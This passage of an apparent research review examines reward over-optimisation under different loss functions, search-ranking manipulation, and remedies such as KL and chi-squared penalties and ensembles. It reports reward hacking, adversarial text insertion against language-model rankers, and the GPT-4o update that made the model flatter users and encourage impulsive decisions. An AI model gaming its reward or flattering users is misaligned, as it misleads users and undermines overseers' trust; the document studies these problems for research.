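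The squared loss keeps gaps from growing too wide, but it also leaves the second gap very small. It penalises a wide gap between a good answer and a terrible one, even though such a gap may be correct. This could be why it scored 92.3 in Liu and colleagues' accuracy test, against 93.3 for the hinge loss. If IPO's advantage in direct alignment is real, the squared loss resisted over-optimisation best but was among the least accurate losses for explicit reward models.

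Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a more formal reason why the shape of the loss might matter. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and every gap is 0. Near that point, a smooth loss f is approximately

f(gap) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · gap + ½ f″(0) · gap².

The middle term widens the gaps and the last term limits them. If the answers come from the current policy, reducing the average squared difference in log-ratios changes the policy in the same direction as reducing the KL divergence. The last term then acts as a built-in KL penalty whose strength depends on the curvature f″(0).

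Nguyen and colleagues applied this to DPO and IPO, but the same calculation works for the hinge loss. Relative to the slope at a gap of 0, the curvature is 1 for IPO's squared loss, 0.5 for DPO's logistic loss and 0 for SLiC's hinge loss, which is a straight line until the gap reaches 1. SLiC therefore begins with no built-in KL penalty. On this reasoning, IPO should over-optimise least and SLiC most. Rafailov and colleagues did find that IPO over-optimised least, but they found SLiC no worse than DPO. The hinge's stopping point may make up for the missing curvature, or an approximation around a gap of 0 may be a poor guide to what happens later.

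The built-in penalty also weakens as the policy moves. Direct alignment normally uses a fixed set of answers, and after some training the policy no longer produces answers like them. Nguyen and colleagues showed that reducing the squared term on these old answers can lower the probability of both answers in a comparison and raise that of answers outside the data. In an example with four possible answers, the squared term and the true KL penalty changed the policy in similar directions when β was large, but when β was small the directions soon diverged and could be opposite. A squared loss may therefore delay over-optimisation without preventing it.

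The pull may not have to be strong. *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes the loss −z · exp(−z), where z is the score gap. Like IPO's squared loss, it is lowest at a gap of 1, but it hardly penalises a wider one. At a gap of 3, its gradient is 0.1, compared with 4 for the squared loss. The paper presents this as an advantage. If policies trained with this loss over-optimised as little as those trained with IPO, a strong pull could not be the reason for IPO's success.

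### A modified hinge loss in larger models

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested a hinge method alongside DPO and IPO on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They found that as a policy made the preferred answers in the comparisons more likely and the others less likely, its own answers could get worse beyond a certain point. They measured quality with a separate reward model, which estimated how often the policy's answers to 433 prompts would beat those of models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

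The best results usually came at intermediate likelihoods. Very wide gaps in likelihood often went with worse answers, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. This counts in favour of the hinge method and casts doubt on the idea that IPO is generally resistant to over-optimisation.

However, their hinge method differed from SLiC as Rafailov and colleagues defined it. It compared the policy's own log-probabilities for the two answers, without subtracting those of the reference policy, and averaged them over the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer. It also had a term that penalised the policy for making the preferred answer less likely than it was under the reference policy. That term directly counteracts the drift towards unseen answers, so any advantage of the method might not come from the hinge at all.

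The averaging also changes what the margin means. Shi and colleagues required a lead of 1 in average log-probability per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, that is a difference of 200 in total log-probability. Many comparisons may never have reached this margin, in which case the hinge loss would have kept producing a gradient from them throughout training.

The hinge method failed differently from DPO and IPO. Shi and colleagues measured how evenly the policy spread its probability over the ten most likely next tokens. With DPO and IPO, the spread became more even at first and then less even, and this reversal often coincided with the start of the decline in quality. With the hinge method, the spread kept becoming more even while the ten tokens' combined probability fell. This made the policy more likely to pick improbable tokens, which can make a model switch languages in the middle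 of an answer.

### How far direct alignment can stand in for reward models

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found follow-up work on DPO and IPO, but no experiment that trained explicit reward models with a hinge loss and tracked the gold reward as optimisation increased. Later papers that repeat the direct alignment result do not always add new evidence. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that humped curves appear with every variant, but it relies on Rafailov and colleagues for this. Its own plot of performance against KL divergence covers DPO and modified versions of it.

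In one respect, direct alignment should favour the hinge loss. The score is the policy's own log-ratio, so the policy stops changing once every comparison reaches the margin. With a separate reward model, the loss limits only the gaps between scores in the training data, and reinforcement learning can still exploit the remaining errors. If stopping at the margin gave strong protection against over-optimisation, we would expect to see it in SLiC, but Rafailov and colleagues saw no clear benefit.

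But the two kinds of training can also fail for different reasons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that over-optimisation in DPO is mainly overfitting to the training comparisons, whereas in RLHF the policy exploits the reward model's errors on newly generated answers. In direct alignment, probability can drift towards an unseen answer that nothing has scored, and no explicit KL penalty applies to the answers the policy currently generates. The hinge loss could therefore have a benefit for reward models that this drift hides in SLiC.

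The form of the score also matters. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, scores based on a language model's probabilities did badly on reworded text, and Liu and colleagues note that the scores implied by DPO generally do worse than explicit reward models. Some of the over-optimisation with SLiC may come from its use of this kind of score rather than from the hinge loss.

The direct alignment results therefore make a large benefit from the hinge loss unlikely, but there could still be a small benefit or a small disadvantage. Theory does not resolve this uncertainty, because Aouad and colleagues' bound is the same for every loss.

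Gao and colleagues' design could answer this question. Researchers would train proxy reward models with the hinge, logistic and squared losses on the same comparisons, then measure the highest gold reward reached by optimising against each one. Best-of-N would test only how each proxy ranks the answers. For reinforcement learning, they would need to tune β separately for each proxy. Otherwise, a proxy with a smaller range of scores could seem to resist over-optimisation better. They would also need noisy labels and several answers per prompt, so that the three proxies could learn different rankings.

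## Did search engines that learned from clicks meet the same problem?

Search engines learned from clicks long before anyone trained a chatbot with a reward model. They had trouble with both wrong labels and optimisation against the score, but the optimisation came from outside the search engine. Picking the top page from a large index can favour one whose score is too high, as best-of-N can, but sorting the same pages again does not make this worse. The problem grows when page authors see the ranking and rewrite their pages to climb it. In reward-model training, the policy itself changes its outputs to raise the score.

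Authors also get less feedback than a policy does. They usually see only where their page ranked, and each change takes effort. A policy in training receives a numerical score for every answer and can produce new answers very easily.

### Clicks follow position as well as relevance

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested the 2002 click rule by tracking students' eye movements as they used Google, with the results reordered for some of them. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw the normal list, five saw the top two results swapped and five saw the list in reverse order. None of them suspected that the results had been changed.

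In an earlier phase with the normal list, students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. This could mean that Google's first result was usually better, so the researchers had judges compare the two results. The table shows the number of searches in which a student clicked on only one of them.

| List shown | Better result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
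|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Even when the second result was better, students chose the first in 15 of 24 cases. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, because users seemed to trust the search engine's order over their own judgment. They also found that clicks depend on the other results in the list. With the reversed list, students clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant, so a click on a poor list is weaker evidence of relevance than a click on a good one.

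The click rule worked well despite both problems. Its comparisons agreed with the judges 88% of the time for the normal list, 80% for the swapped list and 83% for the reversed list, and the differences were not statistically significant. Trust bias does not inflate the rule's comparisons because the rule always prefers the lower of two results. This is also why Joachims had to add random comparisons in 2002.

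### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, found a way to use all the clicks. They divide each click by the probability that the user looked at that position (the propensity). If only one user in five looks at a position, a click there counts five times, to make up for the four users who never saw that result.

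Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. Page A is first in the list, everyone sees it, and it is relevant to 300 of them. Page B is fifth, only 20% see it, and it is relevant to 600. The table shows the expected clicks under three assumptions about how people behave.

| What users click on | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Weighted A | Weighted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every relevant page they see | 300 | 120 | 300 | 600 |
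| Also 10% of the irrelevant pages they see | 370 | 128 | 370 | 640 |
| Every relevant page they see, plus half the irrelevant ones in first place | 650 | 120 | 650 | 600 |

In the first row, the raw clicks favour A by more than two to one, and weighting recovers the true numbers exactly. In the second row, careless clicks inflate both totals but leave B ahead. Joachims and colleagues proved that, with enough data, careless clicks do not change which ranking is best if users click on irrelevant pages at the same rate in every position and less often than on relevant ones.

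The third row adds trust bias, and weighting by the chance of being seen then puts the wrong page ahead. The paper notes that a model of clicks can allow for this by letting the click rate depend on position, but it doesn't give the details. Weighting can't correct for a misleading title either. A page that is useful to nobody but is clicked by half the people who see it would have a weighted total of 500, well above A's true 300. If nobody sees a page, there are no clicks to weight, and the 2020 paper *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* treats this as a separate problem from position bias.

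The new method, Propensity SVM-Rank, keeps the ranking SVM's hinge loss and multiplies it by these weights:

minimise ½ w · w + (C/n) Σⱼ (1/qⱼ) Σ ξⱼᵧ.

Here n is the number of clicks, qⱼ is the propensity of click j, and ξⱼᵧ is the slack when the clicked page is compared with another candidate page y. The inner sum covers all the other candidates, typically a few hundred, including those the user didn't see, so reducing this sum tends to move the clicked page up the ranking.

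The researchers estimated the propensities by swapping the top result with a random lower one in some searches. If the same page gets a fifth as many clicks in fifth place as in first, the propensity in fifth place is about a fifth of the propensity in first. This estimate partly accounts for trust bias, because a page moved down also loses the clicks it got for being first. But relevant and irrelevant pages lose different shares of their clicks, so no single weight per position is right for both.

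In simulations with known relevance, the weighted method kept improving with more clicks and approached the performance of a ranking SVM trained on complete, correct labels. The unweighted version stopped improving early, because more data could not remove a bias that every click shared. With few clicks, the unweighted version did better, because a rare click from far down the list can have a very large weight, which makes the weighted totals vary a lot by chance. Capping the weights helped.

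The researchers then trained both versions on 21 days of clicks from a search engine for scientific articles and compared the rankings on live users. The weighted ranking got more clicks than the unweighted one on 95 queries and fewer on 60, with 102 ties. It also beat the engine's hand-made ranking on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties.

Labellers for reward models normally see both answers, so the chance of being seen matters much less. Order can still affect the result, especially when language models do the labelling. *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (2026) notes that language-model judges are sensitive to the order of the candidates, and *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) shuffles documents before ranking them for the same reason. Shuffling stops order from consistently favouring one kind of answer, but it doesn't correct a judge's preference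 for the wrong qualities.

### Authors who write for the ranker

Even with better labels, authors can still change their pages once the ranking is in use. Researchers call this setting competitive search. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) distinguishes black-hat changes, such as spam, from white-hat changes, which do not lower a page's quality. Either kind can weaken the link between a feature and relevance. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) give the example of a page that repeats the words of the query. Repetition is normally a sign of relevance, but it may be a tactic when authors compete for rank, so it should not automatically raise the score.

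On the real web, the pages, the competitors and the ranking formula all change at once, so Raifer, Raiber and colleagues staged a contest among 52 students, reported in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017). Each student wrote texts of up to 150 words for three of 31 queries, such as "used car parts", and five or six students competed on each query. After each of eight rounds, the students saw the ranking and one another's texts and could revise their own. They earned course credit for ranking high but did not know the formula. The formula was based on LambdaMART, a learned ranker that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

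Students who lost generally made their texts more like the last winner's. A program given only the changes in the texts predicted fairly well which loser would win next. It correctly labelled 87.8% of the losers' texts as winning or losing, while predicting that they would all lose again would have been right for 75.3%.

Raifer and colleagues also showed why copying makes sense. In their model, an author gains 1 for ranking first, minus a small penalty proportional to how much the text changes. The author doesn't know the ranking formula but assumes one kind of text is best and scores fall steadily on either side of it. Moving towards the winner then minimises the author's worst-case regret. The payoff resembles the objective in KL-regularised training, which is also a reward minus a penalty for moving, but here the penalty reflects the burden of editing on the author, and nobody sets it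 to protect quality.

As the contest went on, fewer texts were relevant to their query and the quality of the rankings fell. Keyword stuffing declined until the fifth round, when the organisers increased the reward for ranking high, and then increased again. This looks like over-optimisation, but the rules make it hard to be sure. From the second round, the organisers penalised texts that resembled the relevant example they had given each student, and some students responded by adding irrelevant material. The rankings also give only the order of the texts, so we can't tell whether their scores rose as relevance fell.

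### Did the ranking SVM resist manipulation better?

In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) used the students' texts to compare a ranking SVM with LambdaMART. They trained both on web pages with relevance judgments, ranked the texts from every round, and measured how much each model's ranking changed after the students revised their texts.

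| | Ranking SVM | LambdaMART |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that changed order between rounds | 26.4% | 34.3% |
| How often the top text changed | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| Mean average precision | 0.846 | 0.825 |

The ranking SVM was significantly steadier and ranked the texts at least as well, with no significant difference in precision. But precision could not vary much, because at least three of five judges had called 1,113 of the 1,279 texts relevant.

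Goren and colleagues argue that stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on large weights, makes a ranking steadier. If an edit changes a page's features by a vector v, a score with weights w can change by at most ‖w‖ · ‖v‖, so smaller weights limit how far it moves. However, this bound doesn't account for the gap in scores that the page must cross to change the order. In the earlier three-page example, lowering C to 0.1 halved the weights from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.1). An edit then moves a score half as far, but the gaps between pages are also half as wide, so the same edits change the order. For regularisation to help, it must also change the direction of the weights.

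The experimental evidence is therefore more useful than the bound. The researchers trained ranking SVMs with 189 values of C and found that models with larger weights generally produced less stable rankings. Across all the models, the linear correlation between the length of the weight vector and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.81. The rank correlation was only 0.33, though it rose when they excluded the models with the largest weights, which they had sampled too heavily. LambdaMART's rankings also became less stable when they allowed more and larger trees.

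This suggests that simpler, more strongly regularised rankers are harder to disturb, but it is not evidence for the hinge loss. The two rankers differed in form as well as loss, and no experiment trained the same model with different losses. The students had also been writing for a version of LambdaMART. If they had competed under the ranking SVM, they might have found its weaknesses instead. One weakness of a linear ranker is that raising any feature with a positive weight always raises the score, however high the feature already is. Decision trees can ignore such a change because their output is constant between thresholds.

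A steady ranking isn't necessarily a correct one either. If an author really improves a page, it ought to move up.

### Language models that write to rank higher

In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with language models and used a search ranker instead of human labellers to produce the training data. The models revised short texts for a query, and the ranker sorted the results. They then trained the model with a variant of DPO, using the highest-ranked text as the preferred answer and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one.

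The trained models then competed over 30 rounds on each of 50 new queries. The most successful model, with 8 billion parameters, ranked first in 75% of rounds against four untrained copies of itself and 60% against other untrained models. Five equal competitors would each win 20%. It also did well under rankers not used in its training, but how well depended on the training ranker. A version trained on one ranker won between 44% and 58% of rounds under three others, while a version trained on another won only 27% to 29%. At least some of what the models learned was therefore not specific to one ranker's errors.

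Relevance did not collapse under this pressure. In the first round, the trained model's texts were significantly more relevant than those of its untrained rivals, and its lead shrank by round 30 because the rivals improved. In a separate test, Mordo and colleagues measured faithfulness, roughly the share of sentences in the revised text that the original supports. The trained model scored 0.41 and students scored 0.79. Training to rank higher was probably not the main reason for the model's low score, since the same model had scored 0.35 before training and a much larger untrained model matched the students.

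Many search engines now use a language model to write an answer that cites a few pages, which gives authors a new target. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewrites meant to appeal to the language model, such as adding statistics or sounding more authoritative, on more than 1,900 queries. Most had little effect on how early the model cited a page. Moving the page up the list of results given to the model helped much more, and the benefits shrank as more authors adopted the same method. *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* refers to a 2026 study of ten current engines with a compatible result: measures of a page's content that ignore the query predicted citations only weakly.

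Deliberate attacks can be more effective, at least in the laboratory. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) reports that inserting small amounts of text can shift language models' rankings. The experiments used a simplified system, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work on real search engines with defences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest parallel in a chat system involves feedback from ordinary users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

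OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of such signals. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

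The usual tests did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user signals.

This account shows that OpenAI added user ratings to the reward, that the updated model was more sycophantic and that good results with users did not reveal the problem. But the ratings weren't necessarily the cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It published no comparison of the same model trained with and without the ratings, which would be needed to isolate their effect.

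The account also doesn't show that over-optimisation occurred, since changing the mixture of rewards could make a model more sycophantic without more optimisation. OpenAI did not say how it turned the ratings into a reward or which loss it used, so we can't tell from this episode whether a hinge loss would have helped.

A thumbs-up resembles a click that a search engine counts as an endorsement. It applies to a single answer and comes only from users who choose to rate it. Developers could in principle weight each rating according to how likely the user was to give one, as Propensity SVM-Rank does with clicks. This would correct for some users rating more often than others, but a flattering answer would keep its advantage, as would a page with a misleading title.

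## Which remedies reduce over-optimisation, and do any depend on the loss?

Developers can reduce over-optimisation by restraining the policy, changing the score or collecting better comparisons. Most of these remedies work on any score, whether it comes from the hinge loss or the logistic loss. The exceptions involve the size of the score gaps, which the hinge loss sets through its margin, and tied comparisons, which it largely leaves out.

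### Restraining the policy

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which had an early counterpart in the 50 random comparisons that Joachims added for each clicked page. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The original policy had a true reward of 16.37. Optimising the proxy lowered this to 9.16 without a penalty and raised it to 16.81 with one. These are medians of five runs at the best penalty weight. The researchers used the true reward to find that weight, but a developer would have to guess it because the true reward would not be available.

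In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. Stopping early takes no extra compute, but someone has to notice when the gold reward peaks, and over-optimisation past that point can be hard to undo. When Wolf and colleagues started each round of training from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the weights of earlier policies worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable.

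### Multiplying every score by ten

Early stopping works unchanged with a hinge-trained score, but the weight of a KL penalty has to suit the scale of the scores. Suppose the three summaries of the beach post score 2, 1 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference policy, and someone then multiplies the scores by 10.

| | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 20, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N prefers | First summary | First summary |
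| Policy's probabilities, β = 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 99.995%, 0.005%, almost 0 |
| Policy's probabilities, β = 10 | 37%, 33%, 30% | 67%, 24%, 9% |

Best-of-N makes the same choice either way, but the KL-regularised objective becomes

average 10r − β · KL = 10 · [average r − (β/10) · KL],

so a fixed β restrains the policy only a tenth as much.

The margin of 1 in the hinge loss is an arbitrary unit. If a ranking SVM required a lead of 10 instead, and C were ten times as large, its scores would be exactly ten times as large and in the same order. The logistic loss has no margin to choose, but the scores of a model trained with it can keep growing during training. A value of β that suits a logistic reward model may therefore be far too weak or too strong for a hinge-trained one.

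Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests making the penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the proxy's scores on the original policy's answers. Multiplying the scores by ten then multiplies the penalty by ten. This cancels the effect of the margin, but not differences in the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

### Heavier penalties and capped scores

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a chi-squared penalty, which is much harsher than a KL penalty on answers the reference policy almost never gives. In the thousand-answer example, suppose the worthless answer scores 2 and the others score between 0 and 1. The table shows the optimal policy under several restraints.

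| Restraint | Share of worthless answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | over 99% | under 0.01 |
| KL penalty, best β (about 1/3) | 6% | 0.68 |
| Chi-squared penalty, best weight | about 4% | 0.88 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1, scores capped at 1 | 1% | 0.89 |

A KL penalty strong enough to suppress the worthless answer also keeps the policy from making much use of the good ones. The chi-squared penalty largely avoids this problem.

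The example exaggerates the difference by putting all the error into one extreme score. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, the chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, only 0.13 more than the KL penalty. The standard deviation across runs was 0.27 with KL and 0.07 with chi-squared. The chi-squared penalty also tended to work over a wider range of weights, which matters more to a developer who can't see the true reward.

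Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, applied the same idea to direct alignment. Their method combines the two penalties by replacing log z in DPO's score with z + log z, where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). They proved that the amount of data needed to match a good policy then depends on how well the data cover that policy, rather than every policy training might reach. The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, and they showed that no method can achieve it for general preferences.

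One could put the new score into a hinge loss, although the proof would not automatically carry over. The margin would then put a much tighter limit on how far training raises the preferred answer's probability. With β = 0.1 and the other answer's probability unchanged, a gap of 1 requires the preferred answer to become 22,000 times as likely under the old score but only about 9 times as likely under the new one. Training could still reach the margin by making the other answer thousands of times less likely, because log z falls without limit as z approaches zero.

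The last remedy in the table caps the score and leaves the penalty unchanged. A cap works with either loss, and Kwa and colleagues' results support bounded rewards when errors are heavy-tailed. But the developer has to know how high legitimate scores can go. Scores learned from comparisons have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so a cap of 1 might remove most of the useful differences on one prompt and do nothing on another. Subtracting the average score of some reference answers to the same prompt would reduce this problem. Reshaping the scores does not help best-of-N if it preserves their order.

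### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. Averaging them reduces errors that differ from model to model. If k models have errors with variance σ² and correlation c, the average has an error variance of

σ² · [c + (1 − c)/k].

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than half. If every model gives higher scores to answers with a confident tone because the labellers did, the ensemble will too.

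This helps explain why findings on ensembles are mixed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, combined ensembles with conservative optimisation, which penalises answers on which the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In more recent experiments by Wolf and colleagues, with reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and taking the lowest score improved substantially. By the fourth round, they came close to the best method, which trained a single model on all the comparisons.

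Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism, since an answer gets a high score only if every model scores it highly. If one of five models gives the worthless answer a 2 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.4 and the minimum is 0.

Adding a constant to all of one model's scores can change which answer wins when answers are ranked by their minimum score, but not when they are ranked by their average. Suppose one model scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 0 and 1. The answers' lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the second answer wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the first model's scores doesn't change which answer it prefers, but the lowest scores become −5 and −6, so the first answer wins. Models trained with either loss therefore need a common zero point for each prompt if the minimum is used. They also need similar scales, which may be easier to achieve with a hinge loss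 because its margin is fixed.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, developed a pessimistic method that needs only one reward model. They consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy on the reference policy's answers, then train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They first rescale the proxy to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on those answers. If a policy has an average proxy score of s and a chi-squared divergence of D, its true reward improves by at least

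ρ · s − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − s²)

standard deviations. With s = 1 and D = 1.5, the guaranteed improvement is 0.59 when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 0.5, the bound is −0.11, so the policy might be worse than the original.

Because of the rescaling, the hinge loss's margin makes no difference. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had higher worst-case and average rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their rewards varied less across a large range of correlations. The main difficulty is that nobody knows ρ for a real reward model. If a developer assumes too high a value, the true reward may be worse than any that training allowed for.

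### Regularising the reward model

Hong and colleagues blamed over-optimisation on the uneven growth of hidden representations under the Bradley–Terry loss. Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls the scores in each training batch towards a total of zero. The formula as written squares the batch's average score, so scores of 50 and −50 would cancel out and incur no penalty. But the gradient given in the paper shrinks each score separately, as a penalty on the average squared score would. Either version could be added to a hinge loss.

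They also trained explicit reward models with a hinge loss. A gold model labelled 51,200 comparisons of answers from 17 language models. The table shows how closely each reward model's ranking agreed with the gold model's, measured by Kendall's tau, on new prompts answered by four other language models.

| Reward model | Logistic | Hinge | Logistic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.521 |
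| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.611 |

The hinge loss had no consistent advantage over the logistic loss, and the penalty did at least as well as both in every row. However, Hong and colleagues use "over-optimisation" to mean poor accuracy on unfamiliar data, and they did not train a policy against the hinge models. Dividing each score gap by the size of the two scores, which is a stricter way to stop scores from growing, made agreement worse in every case.

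During policy training, the gold reward kept rising with the penalised reward model but levelled off halfway through with the plain one. In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty raised the policy's win rate on a standard benchmark only from 8.4% to 9.0%, but it cut the average answer length from 2,180 to 1,337. Part of the penalty's effect may come from the scale of the scores. Both policies used a β of 0.05, but the average score rose by about six points during training with the plain model and about two with the penalised one, so the same β probably restrained the second policy more.

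On RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, the strongest version of the penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, so the overall score was almost unchanged.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, found a different problem with the representations. The size of a training update depends on the distance between the two answers' representations as well as on the error in the score gap. A correct program and a nearly identical one with a bug may therefore produce a tiny update even if the model ranks them wrongly. They divided each comparison's loss by this distance, relative to a running average, and gained over 5% on the reasoning category of RewardBench. Hinge-loss updates depend on distance in the same way for any pair short of the margin, so the correction should apply to them too. However, ranking close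 pairs more accurately does not guarantee less over-optimisation.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* adds a term to the training loss that keeps the optimal score gap finite, even when all the labels agree. This rules out only unlimited confidence, although the paper describes it as a theoretical guarantee against over-optimisation. In the thousand-answer example, best-of-N over-optimises even though every score gap is finite.

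Training on tied comparisons can also keep scores from spreading. *SoliReward* uses ties as a regulariser, on the grounds that a model trained only on clear winners tends to overfit to shortcuts. Whether this works can depend on the loss. If developers record a tie as one comparison in each direction, the logistic loss pulls the two scores together. The hinge loss does not when the scores are no more than 1 apart, because the total loss is then always 2. Squaring the hinge fixes this, because the total in that range becomes 2 + 2 · gap², where gap is the difference between the scores, and this is smallest when the scores are equal.

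Another remedy is to penalise a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that this training also made reward models less sensitive to other changes in wording. Policies aligned with these models won up to 59% of comparisons against policies aligned with an ordinary reward model. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) instead refines a finished reward model without retraining it, so the method could in principle be applied to a hinge-trained model. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, this refinement delayed reward hacking, a weaker result than preventing it.

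### Training on ratings as well

Many remedies look better on familiar prompts than on new ones. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on one collection of prompts, then optimised against them using prompts from another. One earlier method, which also trains the reward model to generate text, raised the gold reward in reinforcement learning but lowered it in best-of-N as N grew. Another, which separates length from quality, did the reverse.

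Their own reward model has two heads on the same language model. The comparison head learns from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the ratings head learns to predict ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Because both heads share a representation, it is harder for the comparison head to rely on a single shortcut. Training two separate models and averaging their scores helped in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-N it did worse than an ordinary reward model because the ratings model was weak. The joint model clearly beat all the alternatives in both settings. Its comparison head did about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings head, so the benefit came mostly from the shared training.

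Zhang and colleagues also proved that a higher comparison score implies a higher minimum for the average predicted rating. The minimum can be low, so the rating itself may not rise. A hinge loss could replace the Bradley–Terry loss in the first head, but the theorem would need a new proof. The method also needs ratings from people or a reliable model, and these ratings are harder to collect than comparisons.

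### Collecting comparisons where the policy goes

New comparisons can correct wrong scores, whereas the remedies above mostly limit the damage from them. In the first of Wolf and colleagues' four rounds, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, however they combined the old and new comparisons. In every round, the proxy's scores still drifted away from the gold scores at high divergences, so new data delayed the problem but did not eliminate it.

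Fresh comparisons also work with a hinge loss. Wolf and colleagues compared two answers from the same policy in each round, so the pairs for a prompt normally shared no answers and their gaps could not conflict. Comparing new answers with old ones would show more directly whether the policy had improved, but pairs would then share answers. The hinge loss might then give equal scores to answers that labellers can tell apart, as it did with a, b and c.

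Developers can search for a reward model's mistakes before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write poor, unusual answers that a reward model scores highly. The policy found such answers even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding these answers to the training data made reward models more robust and improved the policies trained against those models. In the thousand-answer example, this would add many comparisons in which the worthless answer, previously rare in the data, is the rejected one, and either loss function would then lower its score.

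Collecting more comparisons only works if someone can recognise the bad answers. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. If labellers like flattery, another round of comparisons will train the reward model to score it higher.
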